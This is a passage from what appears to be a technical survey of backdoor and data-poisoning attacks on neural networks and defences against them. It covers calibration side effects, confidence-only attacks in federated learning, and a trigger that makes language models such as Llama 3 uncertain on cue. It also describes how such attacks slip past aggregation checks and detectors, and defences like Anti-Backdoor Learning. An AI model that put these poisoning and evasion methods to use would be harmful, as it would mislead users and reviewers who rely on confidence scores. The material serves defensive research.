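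A leak can improve the ECE because many networks are already overconfident, and the leak lowers confidence in every class except the target. If a network's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.05, a leak of 0.02 reduces the gap to about 0.03. A defender who saw only the ECE would conclude that the backdoored model was better.

Some clean inputs, however, contain the trigger and can activate the backdoor. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker picks a feature that some training images already have and relabels those images without altering them, so an ordinary image with that feature can later activate the backdoor. Text triggers carry a similar risk. Reese and colleagues found that common phrases were less noticeable than random words but more likely to appear in innocent use.

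In these cases $\pi$ is close to 1 for a few inputs and close to 0 for the rest. If 2% of clean inputs activate the backdoor, the target class's average probability rises about as much as it would with a leak of 0.02 on every input. But the model is confidently wrong on those 2%, so its accuracy falls and it becomes more overconfident.

### Clean-label poisoning works in the other direction

In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so a network that does not learn to detect the trigger learns nothing false from the poisoned images. Confidence on clean inputs changes if the network learns to detect the trigger, because the images stamped with it no longer serve as clean examples of the target class.

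Suppose the attacker stamps a random share $\alpha$ of the target class. The clean examples of that class shrink by the same share, and so do its odds on a clean image:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of target class stamped | Target probability that was 0.95 | Target probability that was 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.950 | 0.499 |
| 25% | 0.934 | 0.429 |
| 40% | 0.919 | 0.375 |
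| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Dirty-label poisoning raises the target class's probability on clean images, while clean-label poisoning lowers it. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the training set contains no clean examples of the target class.

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) set the blue channel of a single pixel to zero in every training image of one class, such as the airplanes in CIFAR-10. They wanted the network to misclassify unaltered airplanes and to classify altered frogs as airplanes. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the resulting model could not correctly classify clean images of the target class. But training and validation accuracy looked normal, because the validation airplanes had the altered pixel too. A calibration check on those validation images would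 have missed the problem for the same reason.

Most attackers want the network to behave normally on clean inputs. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain that the trigger should be enough to make the network predict the target class, but the network should also recognize that class without it. If the attacker adds the trigger to too many of the class's training images, the network relies on the trigger and fails to learn what the class looks like. They added a faint brightness ramp to between 20% and 40% of the training images of one handwritten digit. Even at 40%, accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97%, compared with 99% without an attack. When they added a faint sine wave to 20% of the training images of one class of traffic sign, accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% in every class.

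These results are compatible with a change in confidence, since a drop from 0.95 to 0.92 would not alter any prediction. With fewer stamped images, even that small drop should disappear. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that poisons only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set, and keeps good clean accuracy.

The formula probably understates the effect of heavier poisoning, because it accounts for the number of clean examples but not how well the network learns from them. With fewer clean bird images, for example, the network may learn a poorer representation of birds. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) explains that hiding the natural features of the stamped images, as Turner and colleagues did, makes the model depend on the trigger. This dependence may add to the effect.

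One result suggests that a backdoor can also lower clean accuracy outside the target class. When Wang and colleagues used Barni's sine-wave attack on a 16-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 77.0%. It recovered to 82.9% after they removed the suspected poisoned samples and retrained the network. If the 800 test images were evenly spread over the classes, misclassifying every image in the target class would have lowered accuracy by at most 6.25 points, less than the 7-point drop they observed. Some natural textures may resemble a faint sine wave closely enough to activate the backdoor, but the experiment did not test this.

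### What researchers have measured

Research on backdoors usually measures a model's behaviour on clean inputs only by its accuracy. Abad and colleagues define clean accuracy as the measure of that behaviour. The five metrics in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues are all accuracies, attack success rates (ASRs) or combinations of the two. Research on attacks against calibration itself is an exception, but in *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), for example, the attacker tries to leave clean outputs unaffected.

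*Confidence Matters* provides the closest thing to a direct measurement. Average confidence on clean training samples of the target class stayed near 0.92 as the poisoning rate rose. This is a poor test for a leak, because at $p = 0.92$ a leak of 0.02 would raise the target's probability only to 0.9216. On clean images of the other classes, the same leak would lower a confidence of 0.92 to about 0.90, but the reported average excludes those classes. The samples also came from the training set, where a network's confidence is a poor guide to its calibration on new images.

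Wang and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a very wide range of poisoning rates:

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.9% | – |
| 0.05% | 85.7% | 57.4% |
| 3% | 85.1% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 83.4% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 80.3% | 98.2% |

The drop at the bottom may occur simply because the network has only half as many correctly labelled clean images to learn from. A leak is probably not the cause. If the network misses 1.8% of the triggers at a poisoning rate of 50%, $\pi$ is about 0.018, which would change only very close decisions.

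Confidence may change sooner than test accuracy does. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of backdoored networks on a small clean part of their training data and found 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% but 92% at 10%. A network that gets 8% of these images wrong has probably also become less confident about many others. Wu and colleagues used the comparison to explain why further training on clean data removes some backdoors more easily than others, and they did not report the networks' predicted probabilities.

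A backdoor can raise or lower a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues backdoored 90 digit classifiers, and some made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the original network. *Can You Hear It?* (2021), a study of ultrasonic triggers, found that poisoning slightly improved the clean accuracy of convolutional networks on ten classes and reduced it on the full dataset. For a recurrent network, the pattern was reversed. The study suggests that poisoned samples sometimes act as a regulariser. If so, they might also reduce overconfidence.

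For text, *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) plots the loss of clean and backdoored filters on clean validation messages. This loss is useful here because it depends on the predicted probabilities. However, the paper bases its conclusion on classification results, which were very similar for the two kinds of filter.

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor that activates when dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons, switches off a chosen neuron. It reports a perfect "posterior similarity" of 1, a score that compares the probabilities one backdoored model gives when it receives the same image repeatedly. This score does not measure calibration, because a badly calibrated model could still get a perfect score by repeating its mistakes. Detectors that use dropout or scaled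 parameters to test the stability of a single model's clean predictions have the same limitation.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) already compares each backdoored model with a corresponding clean model under identical conditions, but only on accuracy and attack success rate. A calibration study could train such pairs from the same initial weights, with the samples in the same order, and save the predicted probabilities for every clean test image. Repeating this at the five poisoning rates that Wu and colleagues use, from 0.1% to 10%, would show whether any effect grows with the amount of poison.

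Two controls would help identify the cause. One is to delete the images that the attacker would have poisoned, which isolates the effect of having less clean data. The other is to relabel the same images without adding the trigger. The network would then have no trigger to recognise, so this control gives the largest leak that the formula allows.

Per-class ECE is a better measure of how much probability leaks to the target class than overall ECE, where ordinary overconfidence can cancel the leak's effect. It groups inputs by the probability the model gives one class, then compares that probability with how often the class is correct. On a balanced ten-class test set, a leak of 0.02 in an otherwise calibrated model gives the target class an ECE of 0.018 and each other class an ECE of about 0.002. The target class's average probability, which the same leak raises from 0.100 to 0.118, would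 be a useful second measure because it needs no bins.

Studies of accuracy show why it helps to look at each class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) tested backdoor removal methods on CIFAR-10. In one case, overall clean accuracy changed by only 0.01 percentage points, while the worst-affected class lost 1.47 points. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), a toolkit for building backdoored models, reports a separate accuracy figure for clean examples of the classes whose training images the attacker stamped with a trigger.

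The study would need enough training runs to distinguish a small shift from random variation. If the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.006 across training runs, then by a standard calculation the study would need about 23 clean and 23 backdoored networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.005. A few of each would be enough to detect a shift of 0.02, and matching the seeds might reduce both numbers.

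Researchers could start with existing models. *Odyssey* (2020) describes a collection of 3,460 image classifiers, roughly half of them clean. But its creators discarded backdoored models whose accuracy was not close to that of a clean model, giving a 2% difference as an example. This removes the models likely to have the largest side effects. Wu and colleagues also offer backdoored models for download, sorted by attack and poisoning rate.

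### Why temperature scaling doesn't help with triggered inputs

A defender might hope that a standard correction for overconfidence would also reduce the certainty on triggered inputs. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their 2017 paper, divides all of a model's logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

The defender picks the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out data. Values above 1 lower the model's confidence, and values below 1 raise it. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all logits by the same positive $T$ keeps their order.

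If the held-out data are clean, the choice of $T$ depends only on clean margins. A trigger can produce a much larger margin. The table shows a ten-class model in which the leading class has nine equally strong rivals:

| Margin of predicted class | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.989 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.99999 |

Dividing a margin of 20 by a temperature of 1.5 leaves 13.3, so the model's confidence stays close to 1. To lower it to 0.9, the defender would need a temperature of about 4.6, which would also cut the top row's confidence from 0.978 to 0.29. Weaker triggers produce smaller margins, and scaling lowers confidence on those inputs as much as on clean inputs with the same margins.

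If the backdoor left the model underconfident on clean inputs, the best temperature would be below 1, and temperature scaling would slightly worsen the model's overconfidence on triggered inputs by increasing their margins. At $T = 0.9$, a margin of 20 becomes 22.2.

Adding correctly labelled triggered inputs to the held-out data wouldn't solve the problem either. At $T = 1.5$, a triggered input with a margin of 20 for the wrong class has a loss of at least 13.3. If such inputs make up 1% of the data, they add about 0.13 to the average loss and raise the temperature for clean inputs too. No temperature can lower a ten-class model's confidence below 0.1, even on triggered inputs that it always gets wrong.

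## Can poisoning corrupt confidence while leaving predicted labels alone?

Poisoning can corrupt a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, because rescaling the logits changes only the confidence. Both attackers and defenders can exploit this. An attack of this kind leaves accuracy normal but causes errors in decisions that depend on the confidence score. It shifts confidence deliberately, whereas an ordinary backdoor may shift confidence on clean inputs as a side effect.

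### Why attack the score?

Many systems accept a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. This is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a ResNet-18 that classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. On the 80% of images with the highest confidence, its accuracy was 99.5%. Out of 10,000 images, a system that accepted only those 8,000 would make about 40 errors and leave the other 460 or so errors to a reviewer. If an attacker reversed the order of the confidence scores without changing any predicted labels, all 500 errors would be among the 8,000 accepted images. The selective risk would be 6.25%, worse than the 5% error rate from accepting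 every image.

An attacker can also raise or lower all the scores while keeping them in roughly the same order. This breaks a fixed threshold. A defender with labelled data can choose a new one, but no threshold works if the attacker reverses the order instead.

### Miscalibrating a model for everyone

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates without seeing the data. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, showed that malicious devices can shift the shared model's confidence. These devices train with a temperature $\tau$ in the softmax, so the network needs logits $\tau$ times as large as usual to fit the labels equally well. The finished model runs without the temperature, which leaves its logits $\tau$ times too large.

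In a two-class model, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. With $\tau = 5$, the margin becomes 10 and the confidence 0.99995. With $\tau = 0.2$, the margin becomes 0.4 and the confidence 0.60. In practice, the honest devices pull the logits back towards normal, so the shift is smaller.

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging over five runs:

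| Dataset | Attackers' temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 (no attack) | 91.6% | 0.031 | Underconfident |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.1% | 0.050 | Overconfident |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.4% | 0.053 | Underconfident |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (no attack) | 68.6% | 0.016 | Slightly overconfident |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.6% | 0.135 | Overconfident |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.3% | 0.077 | Underconfident |
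| CIFAR-100 | 1 (no attack) | 36.2% | 0.156 | Overconfident |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.6% | 0.382 | Overconfident |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.4% | 0.116 | Varied between runs |

On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 145% at a temperature of 5, while accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. The rise was this large partly because the classifier was weak. Overconfidence alone cannot push the ECE above the error rate, which was 62% here but would be 12% for a model with 88% accuracy.

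Lowering confidence on CIFAR-100 reduced the ECE because the model was already overconfident. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is more informative. It shifted noticeably even when only 10% of the devices were malicious, and with 40% it moved by 0.18 to 0.19 in the direction the attackers chose.

The usual checks on updates did little to stop the attack. Malicious updates pointed in nearly the same direction as benign ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher. For attacks that flipped labels or added noise, the similarity was 0.31 or less. Two aggregation rules that discard or down-weight suspicious updates cut accuracy to below about 50% without stopping the shift in confidence. A third, which compares updates with one computed on trusted data, kept accuracy higher but only partly reduced the overconfidence.

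### Triage and driving

To measure the practical harm, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier of heart-rhythm recordings across ten devices. Predictions with confidence below 0.9 went to a clinician for review. An overconfidence attack raised the number of wrong predictions that skipped review from 250 to 1,812. An underconfidence attack raised the number of correct predictions sent for needless review from 1,647 to 8,465.

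If the overconfidence attack did not change the number of errors, the honest model also made at least 1,812 errors, and its threshold caught at least 1,562 of them (86%). The attack removed most of that protection without needing to cause more errors.

The driving study used an object detector fine-tuned on street scenes. The detector proposes 100 possible objects per image and gives each a probability of being no object at all. With a temperature of 0.2, these probabilities were too low and the detector reported many false objects. With a temperature of 5, it reported almost no objects. Lee and colleagues counted the reported objects but did not simulate a vehicle's response. This case only loosely fits the description of leaving labels alone, because a detector's output depends on a threshold, so a change in confidence adds or removes objects.

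### What recalibration repaired

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the attacked models with four standard recalibration methods, using 10 to 500 held-out samples. Temperature scaling worked best but did not consistently restore normal calibration. The other three (Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning) improved little with more samples and sometimes increased the error.

If the attack had multiplied every logit by the same number, a single temperature would have undone it exactly. The incomplete repair suggests that the attack affects some inputs more than others, although small validation sets may also have limited the repair. In a real federated system, the validation data would probably also be less representative, since each device holds a small and biased sample.

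Recalibration gives attackers another target, the calibration data. Conformal prediction, for example, uses held-out data to build a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, note that poisoned training or calibration data can significantly alter these sets. They limit the influence of any one sample by combining classifiers trained on separate parts of the training data, and by combining prediction sets calibrated on separate parts of the calibration data.

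In the federated version, devices report scores for how poorly the model fits their calibration samples. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes how malicious devices can report scores near zero to make the prediction ranges too narrow, or very high scores to make them too wide to be useful. This can happen even when the model itself is sound.

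### A trigger that lowers confidence

The temperature attack has no trigger, so anyone with clean labelled data can measure its effect. The attack in *Uncertainty is Fragile* is harder to notice because it changes confidence only when a trigger is present. The attacker fine-tunes a language model so that, when it sees the trigger, it spreads probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question but still gives its original answer a slightly higher probability than the others.

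An invented question with six options shows how this differs from an ordinary backdoor:

| Case | Chosen answer | Confidence | Entropy | Passes a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | B, correct | 0.95 | 0.40 bits | Yes |
| Ordinary backdoor | D, the attacker's choice | 0.99 | 0.10 bits | Yes |
| Backdoor that lowers confidence | B, correct | 0.18 | 2.58 bits | No |

This backdoor keeps a correct answer below the confidence threshold, whereas an ordinary backdoor gets a wrong answer above it. The attack wastes reviewers' time or makes users distrust a good model. The usual attack success rate (ASR) would miss it because the trigger does not push answers towards a target class. A detector that looks for unusually low entropy would miss it too. Some attackers lower the confidence of an ordinary backdoor to avoid detection, but their trigger still changes the label.

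The researchers attacked Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. They used 2,000 questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue, and tested the models on questions about document summaries. The trigger was a short inserted string, a small change to the wording of the prompt, or a rewrite in Shakespearean style.

With the inserted string, uncertainty rose on 100% of the test questions for three models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. These percentages are the study's attack success rates, which count any increase, however small. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy and the size of the conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two rates.

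Accuracy with the trigger stayed close to accuracy without it. Individual answers may still have changed, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. When the probabilities are nearly equal, even a small shift can change the predicted answer. In the example above, the correct answer has a probability of 0.18 and each of the other five has about 0.164.

The effect carried over to other settings for most models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the trigger still raised entropy on 100% of questions for three models, but the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral. On medical exam questions, the rate was high for three models but 57.2% for Mistral. A trigger with random effects would raise entropy on about half the questions, so Mistral's 57.2% may be only slightly better than chance.

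The researchers tested three defences on Mistral. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the rate at 100%, removing suspicious words from the prompt lowered it to 98%, and pruning 20% of the model's weights lowered it to 76.8%. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the options are easy to read. The researchers consider open-ended text much harder to attack in this way, partly because uncertainty is harder to define there.

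### Withholding decisions from a chosen group

A model's owner may also want it to have low confidence on some inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid openly rejecting a group of applicants, so it trains its model to be uncertain about them and sends them through a slow, demanding review. The group's ordinary characteristics serve as the trigger.

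One experiment used a network trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories and lowered its confidence only on willow trees. Accuracy on willows was about 92% before and after. Overall accuracy went from 83.98% to 83.92%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.066 to 0.182.

Willows cannot account for most of that rise, because they make up 1% of the data and changing the confidence of 1% of inputs can move a standard ECE by at most 0.02. The rest must have another cause, such as a shift on other images or a different way of weighting the bins. The effect is clearer in the confidence range that the attack targeted, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.58.

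Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks each confidence bin separately, with a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the deployed model. The audit works only if its data include enough examples from the affected group, so it would miss a confidence backdoor whose trigger never appears in those data.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates a similar denial of service without targeting softmax confidence. The systems it attacks accept a prediction only if a certifier can prove that no small change to the input would change the prediction. Otherwise, they defer to a human or another fallback. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a trigger reduced the share of predictions with such a proof by up to 95 percentage points.

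### Attacks that change only the input

An attacker can also manipulate confidence without touching the training process. In a test-time attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and makes a small change to each input, usually computed for that input. This requires access to the model, repeated queries to it, or a similar model to practise on. A backdoor requires access to the training process, but afterwards the same trigger works on many inputs.

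Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without changing any of its predicted labels. Lowering the model's confidence raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.540, with an average of 74 queries per image. Raising its confidence increased the ECE only to 0.124, close to the model's error rate. The most damaging attack lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones, which brought the ECE to 0.606.

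Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples, which change the label, were worse at catching inputs altered to change only the model's confidence. One detector's score for telling attacked images from clean ones fell from 90 to 54, where 50 is chance. An attack that changes only confidence can leave the input further from the boundary between classes, so a smaller change may be enough.

Reversing the order of the confidence scores works best if the attacker knows which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv used the true labels, and in their strongest attack about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) also tried an attack that doesn't use the true labels and instead lowers high confidence scores and raises low ones.

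They tested four models that answer questions about images, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 and requiring the whole answer to stay identical. A correct answer normally had a higher score than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of pairs. With the true labels, the attack reduced this to 9% or less, and without them to between 26% and 46%. Both ranges are below the 50% expected from random scores. (By contrast, the attacks that Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, aimed at confidence stated in words often changed the answer too.)

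Khanmohammadi and colleagues also set a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, the threshold accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for the models' normal error rate, they found that accepting every answer gave better accuracy than using the threshold.

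## Can poisoned training samples be found by how fast their loss falls?

Poisoned samples can often be found by how fast their loss falls if the trigger is strong and the classifier is an image network trained from scratch. Such a network usually learns the trigger within a few passes through the data, so the poisoned samples reach a low loss before most clean ones do. A lower loss means a higher probability for the sample's label, so finding poisoned samples this way amounts to testing confidence during training. The method is less reliable against weak triggers and at low poisoning rates. Pretrained language models can learn the clean samples before the poisoned ones.

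### Why the network learns the trigger first

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images share the same trigger and label, whereas no single feature appears in all the clean bird images. In the earlier toy model, the margin depends only on the number of samples multiplied by the training time, so a pattern in 5,000 samples reaches any given loss ten times as fast as a feature in 500. The difference is smaller in practice, because a bird has several features that the network can use together.

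Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 samples in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They trained a small residual network on nine versions of the dataset, each poisoned with a different attack at a rate of 10%. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned samples in all nine cases. In six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set). The three slower cases were an attack that used a faint sine wave as its trigger and two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features. In general, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate (ASR).

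Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, approach the question differently. They give the poisoned samples a weight $\beta$ in the training loss:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, and the last term penalises complex models. At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned samples have no effect on training, and at $\beta = 1$ they count as much as any others. A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, falls as $\beta$ rises. If the curve is steep at the start, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned samples have very little weight.

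More poisoned samples, a larger or more visible trigger, and a more flexible model made the curve steeper. Some strongly regularised linear classifiers and support vector machines stayed accurate on clean inputs while barely learning the backdoor.

Deep networks had steep curves in every setting. Cinà and colleagues report the initial slope on a scale that compresses large values towards 1, so a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning and 10 epochs of training scores 0.9955, and a ResNet-50 with 15% poisoning and 50 epochs scores 0.9992. The uncompressed slopes differ greatly. With the poisoned samples at a hundredth of their normal weight, the ResNet-18 showed about a fifth of the total fall in loss, and the ResNet-50 about three quarters. These curves are only indirect evidence about speed, because $\beta$ measures the weight on the poisoned samples, not training time.

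### How Anti-Backdoor Learning separates the samples

Li and colleagues give two reasons why stopping after five epochs and deleting the samples with the lowest loss fails as a defense. First, the loss of poisoned samples falls quickly only on average, so some still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean samples also have a low loss, and by about epoch 20 the two groups overlap.

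Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), keeps the groups apart by changing the training loss. For a sample with ordinary loss $\ell$ and a threshold $\gamma$, the new loss is

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

The sign is positive when a sample's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, so training lowers the loss as usual. If the loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign becomes negative and training raises it. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the labelled class.

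The table shows one update for three samples in a two-class model. To keep the arithmetic simple, the update changes the margin $m$ of the labelled class directly, with a step size of 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of the label, the margin moves by $0.5 \times (1-p)$, up for a sample above the threshold and down for one below it.

| Sample | Probability of label | Loss before | Change in margin | Loss after |
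|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 0.40 | 0.916 | +0.300 | 0.747 |
| Below the threshold | 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.100 | 0.244 |
| Far below the threshold | 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.005 | 0.010 |

A clean sample whose loss falls just below 0.5 gets a strong push back up, so most clean samples stay near the threshold. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned samples get past the threshold because their loss falls so quickly. The last row suggests that they stay below it because the push shrinks with $1-p$ and hardly affects a sample whose loss is already far below the threshold. Training on the poisoned samples still above the threshold also strengthens the model's response to the trigger, which lowers the loss of all the other poisoned samples.

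After 20 epochs, ABL ranks the training set by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues checked how many of the isolated images were poisoned in a BadNets attack, which stamps a small patch on 10% of the training images:

| Dataset | Poisoned share of isolated images, ordinary training | Poisoned share with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 89% | 100% |
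| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

A random selection would be 10% poisoned, and on two of the datasets ordinary training did only modestly better. With the threshold, the isolated set contained only poisoned samples on all three datasets, and threshold values of 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well.

Flooding, an older method that reduces overfitting by keeping the training loss near a fixed level, was about as effective as the new loss in a test with four attacks. Li and colleagues also trained a network with label smoothing, which softens the training labels to limit overconfidence, and isolated the samples it classified most confidently. This defence did much worse than ABL against three of the four attacks, possibly because clean and poisoned samples had similar confidence.

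### Why 500 samples are enough to remove a backdoor

When 10% of the training data is poisoned, isolating 500 samples leaves 4,500 poisoned samples in the rest. Deleting the 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. ABL instead uses the isolated samples to make the network unlearn the trigger.

It first trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs, which restores accuracy on clean images. For the last 20 epochs, it lowers the average loss on the remaining set $D_c$ and raises it on the isolated set $D_b$:

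$$\mathbb{E}_{D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}[\ell]$$

Each term is an average over its own set, so one isolated sample counts as much as 99 of the 49,500 others. If every isolated sample is poisoned, the isolated samples push against the trigger with a combined weight of 1, while the 4,500 poisoned samples in the larger set push in its favour with a combined weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. The push against the trigger is therefore about 11 times as strong.

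The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2 at a poisoning rate of 50% and 1.4 at 70%. Li and colleagues tested both rates on CIFAR-10, still isolating only 1%. The ASR was 100% before the defence at the 50% rate, and afterwards it was as follows:

| Poisoning rate | Push against the trigger relative to push for it | Patch (BadNets) | Trojan | Blended pattern | Trigger that varies by image (Dynamic) |
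|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

The defence weakened as the ratio fell, except against the patch. At 50% poisoning, unlearning also lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 5 percentage points, including a drop from 69.5% to 64.2% for the blended pattern.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on traffic signs and four on the ImageNet subset, almost all at 10% poisoning, the averages were:

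| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

These were strong results in 2021 for a method that needed no clean data. The defence worked less well against the blended pattern, leaving an ASR between 16% and 25% on all three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that this pattern is harder to isolate because it merges with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

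The gains in clean accuracy are probably misleading. The undefended networks were trained without data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, while ABL used it in the 60 epochs of normal training. When the training data contained no poison, ABL reduced accuracy on every dataset by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

### When poisoned samples do not have the lowest loss

Wu and colleagues later compared the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 samples across several attacks, poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples, and the difference was larger with higher poisoning rates or stronger triggers. The network also rarely forgot a poisoned sample after learning it.

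BadNets, the simplest attack, produced exceptions. In some runs the loss on poisoned training samples was no lower than on clean ones, although the trigger worked very well on test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation sometimes cuts the trigger, a small patch, out of the image.

A rough calculation supports this. A common form of augmentation pads the image by 4 pixels on each side, then crops it back to its original size at a random position. If a 3×3 patch sits in the corner, about 40% of the crops remove it completely, leaving an ordinary image with a wrong label and therefore a high loss. If that loss is 2.3 or more, these crops alone bring the average poisoned loss to at least 0.9, even if the network has learned the trigger perfectly. The lowest-loss samples might still be mostly poisoned. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using augmentation only after they had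 isolated the samples.

Whether isolation works can depend on the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues tested ABL against Turner and colleagues' perturbed clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 isolated samples were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so ABL raised the loss on 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place.

The 10% result may be less impressive than it looks. If the poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set, a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 poisons every image in the target class. Isolation then only has to find the right class, because it contains no clean images to pick by mistake.

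ABL can still work at low poisoning rates. Li and colleagues tested it against six attacks at a rate of 1%, including a version of the same clean-label attack, and the ASR after ABL was between 0% and 13.4%. The results therefore depend on details of the attack and the training as well as on the poisoning rate.

Weak attacks cause a related problem for the defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which adds a side branch to the network to absorb whatever is easiest to learn. The branch captured the backdoor sooner at higher poisoning rates. When the attack was weak, the branch also absorbed some easily learned clean features, which lowered the main network's accuracy.

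### The cost of unlearning

A wrongly isolated clean image does more harm in ABL than a mislabelled image would, because unlearning gives the isolated image 99 times the weight of an image in the larger set. Isolating more samples lowers the ASR but catches more clean images. Li and colleagues found that ABL worked reasonably well when they isolated less than 5% of the data, and that clean accuracy fell when they isolated more.

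Later tests on stronger networks found a larger cost. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, and Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, both compared ABL with their own methods:

| Test of ABL | Network and dataset | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 97.7% → 7.7% | 83.6% → 84.8% |
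| Zhao and Wressnegger | WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → 5.5% | 89.6% → 82.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% → 2.7% | 94.0% → 89.4% |
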